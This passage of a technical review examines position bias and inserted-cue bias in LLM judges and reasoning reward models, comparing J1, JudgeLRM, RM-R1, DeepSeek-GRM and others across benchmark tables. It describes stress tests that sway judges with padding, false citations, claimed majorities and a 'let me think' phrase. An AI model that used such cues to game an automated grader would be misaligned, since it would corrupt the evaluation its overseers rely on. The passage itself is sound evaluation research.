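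Much of the gain in consistency may come from fewer errors, because a more accurate judge has fewer uncertain verdicts that the order of the answers could change. On JudgeLM's test pairs, agreement with GPT-4 rose from 76.9% for the Qwen model to 83.7% for JudgeLRM, which is about the same size as the gain in consistency.

It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed to the low flip rate. Chen, Hu and colleagues trained a version of the same Qwen model by ordinary imitation, and it reached 82.0% agreement. They left this version out of their position table, but its flip rate might have been nearly as low.

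GPT-4 is also listed at 85.82% consistency, slightly ahead of JudgeLRM. The comparison is doubtful because the GPT-4 row comes from the original JudgeLM paper and its three shares add up to 94.5% instead of 100%.

None of these figures measures whether the consistent verdicts are right. A judge that always picked the longer answer would score 100% for consistency.

### J1's reward for being right twice

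J1 is trained on each pair of answers in both orders. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a stricter reward for the 8B model, which is 1 only when the judge is right in both orders.

For example, suppose a judge picks the better answer 90% of the time when it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The basic reward averages 0.65, the same as for a judge that is right 65% of the time in either order. If the judgments in the two orders are independent, the stricter reward averages 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for the lopsided judge and 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42 for the balanced one. The stricter reward also rises more when the lopsided judge improves in its weaker order. Raising the 40% to 50% adds 0.09 to the average reward, while raising the 90% to 100% adds only 0.04.

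The drawback of the stricter reward is that a judge gets nothing when its verdict flips after the answers are swapped, just as it gets nothing for being wrong in both orders. A judge that replaces a flip with a consistent mistake therefore loses no reward, whereas under the basic reward it would lose what it earned for the order it got right.

Whitehouse and colleagues tested the remedies on JudgeBench and on PPE Correctness, a set from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* of about 12,700 pairs with checkable answers. In the table, the share that is wrong twice is what remains after subtracting the other two shares, so it can include outputs with no valid verdict.

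| Pairwise judge | PPE: right twice | PPE: flipped | PPE: wrong twice | JudgeBench: right twice | JudgeBench: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, untrained as a judge | 30.2 | 44.1 | 25.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 37.3 | 25.7 | 37.0 | 30.3 | 30.5 |
| J1 8B, one random order | 38.3 | 36.7 | 25.0 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| J1 8B, both orders | 39.1 | 36.8 | 24.1 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| J1 8B, consistency reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 27.4 | 45.4 | 26.0 |
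| J1 70B, both orders | 61.2 | 21.9 | 16.9 | 60.0 | 20.6 |

Training on both orders barely changed the flip rate on PPE Correctness, which was 36.7% with one random order and 36.8% with both. JudgeBench showed an improvement, but only of 18 out of 350 pairs. A random order already prevents position from predicting the right verdict across the training set, which may be why adding the other order made so little difference.

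The consistency reward had a larger effect, cutting flips on PPE Correctness by 8.1 points, from 36.8% to 28.7%. The share of pairs that J1 got right in both orders rose by only 4.8 points, so the other 3.3 points became pairs it got wrong in both orders.

The accuracies in each order suggest an even less favorable split. J1's accuracy in the two orders was 59.2% and 58.4% before the change and 58.4% and 58.2% afterwards, so its average fell from 58.8% to 58.3%. The earlier accuracies imply that J1 had been right in exactly one order on 39.4% of pairs, not 36.8%, perhaps because some outputs contained no valid verdict. On that count, J1 became right in both orders on 4.8% of pairs and wrong in both on 5.8%.

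The consistency reward therefore made the 8B J1's verdicts depend less on the order of the answers. It didn't make the model better at telling which answer was right, so fewer errors can't explain the change. But consistency also has a drawback in training, because a consistent mistake rewards the wrong answer every time. A verdict that flips with the order favors each answer about half the time if a program shuffles them, so the effects tend to cancel.

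EvalPlanner 8B is a more extreme case of consistency without accuracy. It changes its verdict on 25.7% of PPE pairs when the answers are swapped, fewer than any 8B pairwise version of J1, yet it is right in both orders on only 37.3%. When its verdict stays the same, it is right about half the time, no better than chance, compared with 62% for J1 with the consistency reward.

On JudgeBench, the consistency reward seems to have reversed J1's preference for one position, much as training did with JudgeLRM. With the basic reward, J1 8B scored 63.1% in one order and 51.4% in the other. With the consistency reward, it scored 52.3% and 64.6%. Gaps this large probably mean that J1 prefers one position and that the right answer is in that position more often in one order than in the other. The untrained Llama's gap is in the same direction as the basic J1's (67.4% and 42.3%), and EvalPlanner's is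 in the opposite direction (38.2% and 62.8%). These judges show hardly any gap on PPE Correctness, presumably because the right answer comes first about as often as second, so the effects of a preference cancel.

Increasing the model's size helped more than either remedy. The 70B J1, trained with the basic reward, changes its verdict on 21.9% of PPE pairs and 20.6% of JudgeBench pairs. Its JudgeBench accuracy is also fairly close in the two orders, at 68.9% and 72.6%. Whitehouse and colleagues acknowledge that 20% is still a significant fraction. They don't report results for a 70B pairwise model trained with the consistency reward.

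### Judging one answer at a time

The third remedy is to show the judge only one answer at a time. The pointwise J1 reads the question and an answer, reasons, and gives a score from 0 to 10 with up to one decimal place. Whitehouse and colleagues trained it on the same pairs, without any correct scores. The judge scores each answer in a pair separately, and both judgments earn a reward if the better answer gets the higher score.

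Order can't affect such a judge, but a pair can still end without a winner if both answers receive the same score.

| Pointwise judge | PPE: right | PPE: tied | JudgeBench: right | JudgeBench: tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, untrained as a judge | 42.9 | 25.1 | 46.3 | 26.9 |
| J1 8B | 53.8 | 9.4 | 57.7 | 8.0 |
| J1 70B | 65.0 | 13.7 | 60.0 | 16.6 |

On JudgeBench, the untrained Llama 8B rises from 32.3% to 46.3% when it scores answers one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs. That puts it three pairs ahead of the best pairwise 8B J1, which scores 45.4%. Training then raises the pointwise model to 57.7%, so the format change and the training contribute similar amounts.

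Most of this advantage comes from the way position-consistent accuracy treats uncertainty, however. Guessing earns a pairwise judge only 25%, while a pointwise judge that gives random scores, and never the same score twice, ranks half of the pairs correctly. A fairer comparison gives each tie half credit, as if a coin toss settled it, and uses the pairwise judge's average accuracy over the two orders:

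| Model | PPE: pairwise | PPE: pointwise | JudgeBench: pairwise | JudgeBench: pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, untrained as a judge | 54.4 | 55.5 | 54.9 | 59.8 |
| J1 8B (pairwise version with consistency reward) | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.5 | 61.7 |
| J1 70B | 72.6 | 71.9 | 70.8 | 68.3 |

By this measure, pointwise and pairwise judging are about equally accurate on PPE Correctness at 8B, and pairwise is slightly ahead at 70B. With only 350 pairs in JudgeBench, the differences there are all small enough, or nearly small enough, to be due to chance. Pointwise judging removes order effects, but it doesn't make J1 much better at finding the right answer.

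The main drawback of pointwise judging is ties. On PPE Preference, a set of 10,200 human preferences, the 70B J1 scores 66.3% as a pairwise judge and 50.6% as a pointwise one. Many of these answers are probably close in quality, so the pointwise judge often gives both the same score and gets no credit. Averaging 32 scores per answer takes 32 times as many judgments, but it breaks most of the ties and raises the pointwise result to 65.1%. It also raises the pointwise result on PPE Correctness from 65.0% to 74.8%, slightly above the 73.7% that the pairwise model reaches by voting over 32 judgments.

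Ties also matter when the judge trains another model, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score.

Scoring answers separately can also change which one wins. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges' direct scores with their pairwise verdicts and found widespread disagreement between the two, even for leading models. Switching to pointwise judging to avoid flips may therefore change other verdicts too. It also doesn't prevent other biases, since a judge can still score a long answer higher than it deserves.

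### Why DeepSeek-GRM can still depend on order

DeepSeek-GRM receives all the answers in one prompt, so each score can depend on the other answers and on their order, even though Liu and colleagues call the model pointwise.

Results from the other families show that giving each answer its own score isn't enough to prevent position bias if the judge can see both answers. JudgeLRM scores both answers in one prompt and flips on 15.5% of pairs. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained an 8B J1 that reads two answers and scores both instead of naming a winner. Its position-consistent accuracy on JudgeBench was 41.7%, compared with 42.0% for the version that names a winner and 57.7% for the version that reads one answer at a time.

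Liu and colleagues' shuffling works best with many judgments. Suppose the better answer deserves a lead of half a point on average, but DeepSeek-GRM adds one point to whichever answer comes first. In a single judgment, order decides the winner. Over 32 judgments in random order, the better answer's half-point leads add up to 16 points. One answer typically comes first about six more times than the other, which shifts the total by about six points, so order rarely changes the result. Using each order exactly 16 times would cancel the effect.

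Liu and colleagues also shuffle the answers before breaking ties. Their program picks the first answer with the highest score, so without shuffling, every tie would go to the answer listed first.

A simpler approach is to judge each pair in both orders. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* when they use their own judge to train a policy. An answer earns 1 if it beats a reference answer in both orders, 0.5 if the verdict flips and 0 if it loses in both. When they build a fixed set of preference pairs instead, they discard every pair whose verdict flips.

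Averaging over both answer orders makes verdicts steadier but seldom more accurate. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared this method with using a single order, testing 18 judges on 1,500 RewardBench pairs and all 350 JudgeBench pairs. After correcting for the number of judges, only Gemini 3 Flash improved significantly, by 6.1 points on held-out JudgeBench pairs. It often reversed its verdict with high confidence when the answers were swapped. Most of the other judges probably reversed theirs because they couldn't distinguish the better answer, and averaging doesn't fix that.

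### Measurements by other groups

*ReflectRM*, from April 2026, has one of the broadest tests of position-consistent accuracy. It covers all of JudgeBench and 1,000 random pairs from each of RewardBench, RM-Bench, RMB and PPE Preference. All the models tested are versions of Qwen3 with 4 or 8 billion parameters. The paper compares ReflectRM's accuracy with published scores for RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM, but the position test doesn't include those two models, J1 or JudgeLRM.

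ReflectRM's results are still useful because one version was trained with GRPO on preference pairs alone, much as the 2025 families were. The full method also trains the model to compare its own analyses.

| Model and test | Untrained as a judge | Reinforcement learning on preference pairs | Full ReflectRM method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, average of five benchmarks | 54.3 | 59.7 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, JudgeBench | 49.3 | 53.1 | 54.9 |
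| Qwen3 8B, average of five benchmarks | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, JudgeBench | 52.7 | 48.9 | 56.3 |

*ReflectRM*'s 4B model gains 10.2 points over the same model without judge training, though the abstract describes this as an improvement over "leading GRMs" (generative reward models). The method's lead over ordinary reinforcement learning is 4.8 points at 4B and 2.7 at 8B. Part of that lead comes from extra computation, since the full method writes eight judgments and makes seven comparisons between them. With a single judgment, the 4B model trained with *ReflectRM* scores 61.7, which is 2.0 points above the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

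Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the 4B model's dependence on answer order much more than it reduced its errors. On the four benchmarks other than JudgeBench, its average single-order accuracy rose from 72.7 to 73.5, while its position-consistent accuracy rose from 55.6 to 61.3. By the formula above, its flip rate fell from about 34% to 24%. For the 8B model, the same formula gives a drop from 27% to 24%. These flip rates are rough estimates, because the single-order scores cover whole benchmarks and the position-consistent scores cover only samples of them.

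The gain at 8B is small, and on JudgeBench the 8B model got worse by 3.8 points, which is within sampling error. When the group repeated the 4B experiment with different preference pairs, ordinary reinforcement learning added 4.4 points to the five-benchmark average, close to the original 5.4. *ConsistRM* (2026) reported a smaller gain for a similar baseline, 1.4 points in consistency on RewardBench and JudgeBench. The paper's own method, which uses the model's consistency to produce training labels, gained 5.3 points.

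*ReflectRM* also switched off Qwen3's built-in reasoning mode. Its models write only a short analysis before the verdict, so the test is weak evidence about judges that reason at length.

In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared judges on three sets of fairly easy pairs and on the harder JudgeBench. Judges flipped more often as difficulty rose, including those trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers interpret the flips as guessing, which fits the evidence that judges fall back on position when they can't work out the answer. JudgeLRM's 15.5% flip rate was measured on ordinary chat pairs, so it would probably be higher on JudgeBench.

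J1's training can't correct a judge that always picks the first answer. Such a judge is never right in both orders, so its consistency reward is always 0. Xu, Zhou and colleagues propose a change to GRPO that fixes this.

The new version adds an advantage calculated over the judgments in both orders together. If this judge writes four judgments in each order, the four with the better answer first get a reward of 1 and the other four get 0. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 when the better answer comes first and −1 when it comes second. The update now discourages picking the first answer only when it is wrong. The method also keeps the ordinary advantage, because Xu, Zhou and colleagues warn that using only the joint one may lower performance. Their 7B judge beat the next best judge of up to 14B parameters by 13% on JudgeBench, but this result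 also comes from the judge's own developers.

Xu, Liu and colleagues, a rival group, tested RM-R1 more directly. They ran its 7B versions on InfoBench, a test of following instructions, and then reversed the order of the answers. Accuracy changed by 11.9 points for the Qwen version and 9.9 points for the distilled one. Accuracy can change only if verdicts change, and changes in opposite directions cancel out, so the Qwen version must have changed its verdict on at least 11.9% of pairs and the distilled one on at least 9.9%.

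RRM-7B, the small model from *Reward Reasoning Model* and also a reasoning judge trained with reinforcement learning, did much worse on the same test. Its accuracy on a set of instruction-following pairs from PPE changed by 46.2 points when the answers were swapped, so its verdict flipped on at least 46% of them. A rival team ran the test, so an unsuitable prompt could explain some of this. Even so, the result suggests that reasoning before a verdict isn't enough to prevent position bias. Xu, Liu and colleagues attribute their own judge's lower position bias to shuffling the answers during training.

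More capable reasoning models now rarely flip, even on hard pairs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026) reports that general-purpose judges with thinking on flip on 1.4% to 2.6% of JudgeBench pairs. GPT-5.6 without reasoning flips on 9.7%, and Anthropic's smaller Haiku on 29.3%. The 70B J1's 20.6% is therefore high by current standards, although it was a clear improvement on the 8B versions in 2025. The low rates are probably due largely to general ability, since a judge that can solve the question has little need to guess.

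Written reasoning seems to matter most for weaker models. When *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* told judges to give their verdicts directly, weaker ones such as Qwen3-30B became much less stable on hard comparisons. A few of the strongest, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed as stable as before or improved slightly.

No outside group seems to have published flip rates for J1, DeepSeek-GRM or JudgeLRM, and the outside test of RM-R1 covers only its smallest versions. JudgeLRM would be the easiest to check, because its 7B weights are public and its developers' test requires only two judgments per pair. Running that test on pairs that GPT-4 didn't label could also show whether JudgeLRM prefers the second answer there too.

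## Length padding, irrelevant text and other inserted cues

Besides swapping the order of two answers, bias tests can insert a cue that should make no difference, such as padding or an irrelevant sentence. At least seven studies from 2025 and 2026 use inserted cues, but none of the seven covers DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1, J1 or JudgeLRM. They test general-purpose models, including some that those four families were built on, and a judge that another group trained in much the same way as RM-R1.

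### Four cues and where they go

Many of these tests reuse material from CALM, the catalogue of judge biases that *Justice or Prejudice?* introduced in 2024. Some tests pad an answer to make it longer without adding information. Others insert an irrelevant sentence, such as one saying that the assistant behind one answer loves pasta. Tests can also add a claim that 90% of people prefer one answer, or a false citation to an invented book, link or quotation. None of these cues should change which answer wins.

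The biases a test can reveal depend on which answer gets the cue. Adding a citation to the worse answer can expose a judge that favors citations, but exposing one that penalizes them requires adding it to the better answer. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) point out in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that CALM puts most of its cues on the worse answer, where a judge that penalizes the cue looks robust and may even gain accuracy. They therefore padded each answer in turn.

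### Verdicts that change without a cue

The usual measure is the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the insertion. On its own it mixes bias with the random changes that many judges make anyway. Lukassen and colleagues send each original prompt twice to measure this, and subtract:

excess = repeat rate − robustness rate.

Suppose a cue changes 20 verdicts in 100, and the judge also reverses 10 in 100 at random. About 2 of the 20 changed verdicts flip back by chance, and about 8 of the other 80 flip by chance. The test therefore shows 26 changed verdicts, a robustness rate of 74%. Repeating the prompt without the cue changes 10 verdicts, and subtracting these from the 26 leaves an estimated effect of 16 points. This is 4 points below the true effect of 20, while the uncorrected figure is 6 points above it.

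Accounting for how often a judge repeats its verdict on unchanged input can reverse a robustness ranking. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, tested six general-purpose judges on nine of CALM's biases. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest robustness rate, 74.2%, and Google's DiffusionGemma had the highest, 87.9%. But Haiku repeated only 80.7% of its verdicts when nothing changed, compared with 96.9% for DiffusionGemma. The cues therefore lowered consistency by about 6.5 points for Haiku and 9 points for DiffusionGemma. These differences are approximate, because in one of the nine tests a changed verdict is the right response.

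This correction is especially important when comparing scalar and reasoning reward models, because random changes affect only the reasoning judge's robustness rate. Lukassen and colleagues found the same problem with models that return a probability for each answer and write no text. The typical model of this kind beat the typical 2026 chat model in eight of eleven tests when measured by robustness rate, but in only three when measured by excess.

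### How JudgeBiasBench works

Zhou and colleagues published JudgeBiasBench in March 2026. It covers 12 biases, each with 500 pairs sampled from HelpSteer3-Preference, a collection of human preferences. Seven of the biases concern the style of an answer: length, citations, formatting, confidence, flattery, emotional tone and needless detail. Two concern the surrounding prompt: a claimed majority, and the phrase "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" between the two answers. The others are position, gender and race. The benchmark does not test plainly irrelevant sentences like the one about pasta.

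For the style biases, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites both answers, removing the feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one. For gender and race, the better answer gets a prefix such as "I am a woman." Gemini 2.5 Pro then judges the altered pairs for these nine biases, and the benchmark keeps a pair only if its choice matches the original human label. This leaves between 291 and 397 pairs per bias. For each of the other three biases, the benchmark keeps all 500 pairs.

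The filter is meant to remove pairs in which rewriting improved the worse answer, but it evidently removes others too. A prefix about gender or race can't make an answer worse, yet 173 gender pairs and 203 race pairs failed the check. In those cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro either disagreed with the human label even without the cue or was swayed by the cue. Because Gemini is a reasoning model, the filter probably gives an advantage to other reasoning models by discarding pairs that such models get wrong.

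The benchmark's metric, the bias sensitivity rate, is

(verdicts right before and wrong after the insertion) / (verdicts right before).

The rate isn't compared with how often a judge changes its verdict when the same input is repeated, so a judge that reversed 10% of its verdicts at random would score 10% without any bias. The number of verdicts that change from wrong to right gives a rough check on this. After the insertions, 444 of DeepSeek-R1's verdicts changed from right to wrong and 222 changed from wrong to right, which lowered its accuracy by 4.9 points.

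### Results by bias

The 11 generative judges are seven prompted general-purpose models and four models trained for judging: JudgeLM, Auto-J, Prometheus and Selene. None is a reasoning reward model trained with reinforcement learning, although Zhou and colleagues cite one, JudgeLRM. The closest are DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, two general reasoning models. The seven scalar judges include two from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series.

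The table gives the bias sensitivity, in percent, of seven of the 18 judges. Lower is better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, and Kimi-K2 is a large model without a separate reasoning stage. Skywork is the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which scores one answer at a time, so three of the tests don't apply to it.

| Inserted cue | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Kimi-K2 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Skywork |
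|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 22.5 | 30.5 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 12.5 |
| False citation | 10.6 | 5.6 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 12.9 | 20.9 | 3.5 |
| Formatting | 17.6 | 13.7 | 22.1 | 12.2 | 22.4 | 42.2 | 22.2 |
| Confident tone | 11.6 | 10.3 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 17.7 | 23.3 | 7.0 |
| Flattery | 9.2 | 14.8 | 8.1 | 11.9 | 26.9 | 27.6 | 10.5 |
| Emotional tone | 6.7 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 10.6 | 12.3 | 6.5 |
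| Needless detail | 10.0 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 12.5 | 15.9 | 7.8 |
| Gender | 8.9 | 18.9 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 22.0 | 19.0 |
| Race | 13.7 | 25.5 | 12.7 | 16.9 | 29.5 | 28.8 | 18.0 |
| Claimed majority | 15.1 | 8.8 | 19.5 | 22.6 | 21.7 | 31.0 | – |
| "Let me think" | 11.4 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 8.7 | 7.1 | 33.7 | – |
| Position | 7.9 | 9.1 | 9.6 | 25.4 | 45.8 | 30.0 | – |
| Average of the first nine | 12.0 | 14.1 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 20.8 | 24.6 | 11.4 |
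| Average of all | 11.8 | 12.3 | 10.2 | 12.4 | 22.2 | 26.9 | – |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning reduces bias, but Kimi-K2, which lacks it, scores almost the same as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. It does better than both on the nine cues inside the answers. Its overall average suffers mainly from position, and also from the claimed majority, where DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini do clearly better. Kimi-K2 also has a smaller net loss of accuracy, at 2.2 points against 4.5 for o4-mini and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1. These results are more striking because the filter should have helped the reasoning models.

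Length is the worst bias for both DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. DeepSeek-R1 changed 22.5% of its correct verdicts when the better answer was shortened and the worse one lengthened, compared with 13.0% for Kimi-K2 and 12.5% for the scalar model. Each figure is based on roughly 250 verdicts, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. Some of those changes may be justified, since shortening the better answer can remove something useful. Two human annotators found the better answer still better in all 16 length pairs they checked, but with so few pairs, as many as one in six rewrites could still have reversed which answer was better.

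Zhou and colleagues find that length and formatting bias persist across judges. They conclude the same about position bias, but DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Claude all score below 10% on it. The position test counts a failure only when the worse answer wins after being moved to first place, so a judge that favours the second answer, as JudgeLRM does, could look robust.

The finding that prompted general-purpose models are more robust than specialised judges comes from comparing models of very different sizes. The four specialised judges have only 7 to 13 billion parameters. Selene scores 23.9%, JudgeLM 31.6%, Auto-J 38.5% and Prometheus 42.4% (lower is better), while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi-K2 score between 10% and 13%. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older general-purpose model, scores 35.2%, worse than Selene and JudgeLM. Among small prompted models, Qwen3-8B does slightly better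 than Selene at 22.2%, and Qwen2.5-7B slightly worse at 26.9%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that training a model to judge makes it more biased, and none of these judges was trained the way the four families were.

Models with nearly equal accuracy can also differ widely in bias. Skywork-Reward-V2 and a model released with RewardBench 2, both scalar models built on Llama 3.1 8B, judge 83.0% and 83.1% of the unaltered pairs correctly. Their bias sensitivities are 11.4% and 23.3%, which means that cues make the second model lose about twice as many correct verdicts. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to Skywork's larger and cleaner preference data.

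### Switching reasoning on and off

Comparing one model with thinking on and off avoids the differences between model families. In the padding test by Jayarao and colleagues, thinking raised the small Qwen3 judge's consistency by almost ten points. They don't report how often the judge repeats its verdict when nothing is changed, but their test with an irrelevant sentence can serve as a rough baseline, since that sentence is a weaker cue than padding.

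On RewardBench's reasoning problems, padding changed 12% of verdicts without thinking, and the irrelevant sentence changed 16%. Most of these changes probably came from guessing, and thinking cut both figures to 5% or less. On Chat Hard, where the wrong answers look attractive, padding changed 41% of verdicts without thinking and 28% with it, while the irrelevant sentence changed 16% and 11%. The gap between padding and the irrelevant sentence, a rough measure of length bias, fell from about 25 points to 17 with thinking, so most of the bias remained.

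Wang, Lou and colleagues made a similar comparison using false claims that a majority backed the wrong answer. Averaged over four sets of preferences, DeepSeek-V3 lost 32.5 points of accuracy and DeepSeek-R1 lost 20.5. Llama 3.3 70B lost 36.5 points, and the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost 27.8. The reasoning model lost less in both pairs, although the paper describes reasoning models as more vulnerable to this cue. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, lost only 7.3 points.

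Results were less favourable for false authority. When an invented authority backed a wrong answer to a factual question, the distilled Llama lost an average of 20 points, compared with 14 for ordinary Llama 3.3. DeepSeek-R1 lost 11 and DeepSeek-V3 lost 22. A model trained to imitate a reasoning model therefore doesn't always gain that model's resistance to a cue.

These results matter for J1 because its 70B version started from Llama 3.3 70B. J1's training pairs give it no direct practice at rejecting a false majority. It may have become more resistant by learning to check answers more carefully, but none of these studies measured whether it did.

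### "Let me think"

Wang, Lou and colleagues first reported that inserting a phrase that resembles reasoning, such as "wait, let me think about it", between two answers made judges more likely to pick the second. This may be because a corrected conclusion often follows such phrases in training text.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, tested 17 general models on this cue and several like it, always placing the wrong answer second. On preference data, almost every model became less accurate, by 10 to 15 points in the worst cases. On factual questions, the drop was usually between 2 and 9 points. In a first test with history questions, "let me think" lowered the accuracy of reasoning models much more than that of ordinary ones.

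The study included the R1-distilled Qwen models that some versions of RM-R1 start from. At 7B and 14B, ordinary Qwen2.5 models kept more of their verdicts than the distilled models did. At 32B, the ordinary and distilled models had similar accuracy, but the distilled model's robustness rate was almost 15 points lower. Without a repeat baseline, some of that difference could come from less stable sampling. The fall in accuracy is stronger evidence, because random changes would also correct some wrong verdicts.

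Starting from ordinary Qwen2.5 doesn't remove the problem. On JudgeBiasBench, Qwen2.5-7B lost 33.7% of its correct verdicts when the phrase was inserted, compared with 11.4% for the full DeepSeek-R1. RM-R1's reinforcement learning may have reduced this weakness, but rewarding correct verdicts wouldn't specifically train against it unless the phrase appears between answers in the training data.

A single inserted sentence can do more harm than a longer passage of fake reasoning. When Wang, Tang and colleagues added a sentence after both answers saying that most experts agreed with the wrong one, reasoning models kept only 40% of their verdicts on preference data. They kept 60% when the added text was a longer passage full of apparent second thoughts. Asking the models to reflect on their judgment sometimes lowered accuracy, by as much as 8% for reasoning models on preference data.

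### Padding and distraction in late 2026

By October 2026, general-purpose judges had largely stopped rewarding padding. The table shows robustness rates in percent from tests by Lukassen and colleagues, with the excess in parentheses. The first two judges date from 2024 or earlier and the other five from 2026.

| Judge | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
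| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81 (16) | 90 (7) | 92 (4) |
| GPT-4o | 97 (2) | 95 (4) | 90 (5) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96 (3) | 80 (19) | 98 (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98 (1) | 86 (14) | 94 (2) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98 (1) | 86 (13) | 90 (7) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97 (0) | 87 (10) | 90 (1) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99 (1) | 82 (17) | 88 (4) |

The median 2026 judge keeps 98% of its verdicts when the worse answer is padded, compared with 99% when nothing changes. When the better answer is padded, the median falls to 86%. These judges penalize length, which the usual test can't detect because it pads only the worse answer. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write answers that are too short.

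Both answers in these pairs reach the correct result, and the better one is better because it is clearer. Padding can remove that advantage, so some of the 10 to 19 points may reflect a reasonable change in judgment.

An irrelevant sentence now has little effect. The median robustness rate is 90%, but the judges repeat a median of only 96% of their verdicts even without the added sentence, and four of the five have an excess of 4 points or less. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 7 points, meets the researchers' threshold for a bias, which is a 95% confidence interval entirely above 5 points.

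False citations still strongly affect verdicts, and modern judges mostly penalize answers that contain them. Adding one to the better answer changed 26 to 35 verdicts in 100 beyond chance in the 2026 judges. Casu and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in a different set of models, where 89% of the verdicts that changed after a fabricated citation was added moved away from the answer containing it. It is reasonable to be suspicious of a fake citation, but adding one doesn't make the rest of the answer any worse.

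Qwen3.8-27B writes an explanation before its verdict, while Perplexity Decider and Clef, two models in the study that build on it, return only probabilities. Comparing them gives a rough test of whether written explanations protect against inserted cues. A claimed majority changed 26 and 27 of the two models' verdicts per 100 beyond chance, but only 6 of Qwen3.8's. On the same measure, padding the better answer changed 2 and 6 of the two models' verdicts and 10 of Qwen3.8's. The models also differ in fine-tuning, so the missing explanation may not be the cause. Still, the results don't support the idea that writing an explanation first protects against every cue.

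### Training on biased wrong answers

None of the four families receives a reward for ignoring a particular cue. Zhou and colleagues trained a judge to ignore such cues by changing its data. For each style bias, they had GPT-4o write an extra rejected answer that contains a subtle error and strongly displays the feature. One such answer might be a long, confident explanation of why 0.11 is larger than 0.9. GPT-4o then checked that the preferred answer was still better, which removed 11.9% of the new pairs.

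The judge started from Qwen2.5-7B, which is the same size and series as the models that the 7B JudgeLRM and the smallest RM-R1 started from. It was first trained to imitate a small set of GPT-4o reasoning traces, then trained with GRPO using a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, with a penalty of 0.5 for a broken format. One version was trained without the biased answers. Because its training closely resembles RM-R1's, this version gives the best available estimate of how ordinary judge training affects these biases.

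| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with cue | Bias sensitivity | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 | 37.1 | 45.8 |
| Imitation only | 72.8 | 60.8 | 26.4 | 41.4 | 49.9 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, ordinary pairs | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 53.4 | 61.8 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, biased pairs added | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 49.7 | 59.3 |

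Ordinary reinforcement learning cut bias sensitivity from 26.9% to 20.7%, and the accuracy lost to the cues fell only from 10.4 points to 8.2. Over the same training, the judge's JudgeBench score rose by 16.3 points, so it improved much more at finding right answers than at ignoring cues.

Adding the biased pairs roughly halved the sensitivity again. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points on JudgeBench, 2.5 on RM-Bench and about 1 on the unaltered pairs. The JudgeBench drop is 13 of 350 pairs and could be due to chance. When the biased pairs made up half of the training set instead of a fifth, sensitivity was no lower, at 11.9%, and accuracy on RMB fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

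The judge is more accurate with the cues (77.4%) than without them (72.1%). A judge that ignored the cues should score about the same both times. This one seems to have learned that padding, bold type or a confident tone marks the wrong answer, which was true of every extra answer GPT-4o wrote for its training. It is also true of JudgeBiasBench's style tests, so a judge that has reversed its bias looks unbiased there. On a pair where the better answer is long and well formatted, the reversed bias would push the judge toward the worse one.

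Written reasoning made a smaller difference than the biased pairs. A version that learned to give verdicts without reasoning in the first stage, then had the same reinforcement learning, had a sensitivity of 14.3%. Versions that imitated reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o scored 12.1%, 14.1% and 10.8% respectively, so the choice of teacher mattered as much as having one. Biased pairs, combined with a new training objective, also lowered sensitivity from 33.3% to 12.2% in a scalar model that started from Qwen2.5-7B and writes no text.

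RM-R1's OffsetBias pairs serve a similar purpose but cover fewer kinds of cue. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate judgments on a mixture that included OffsetBias, and its sensitivity was 20.5%, almost the same as after reinforcement learning on ordinary pairs. RM-R1 learns from its OffsetBias pairs through reinforcement learning, which may make them more effective.

### Making the cue uninformative

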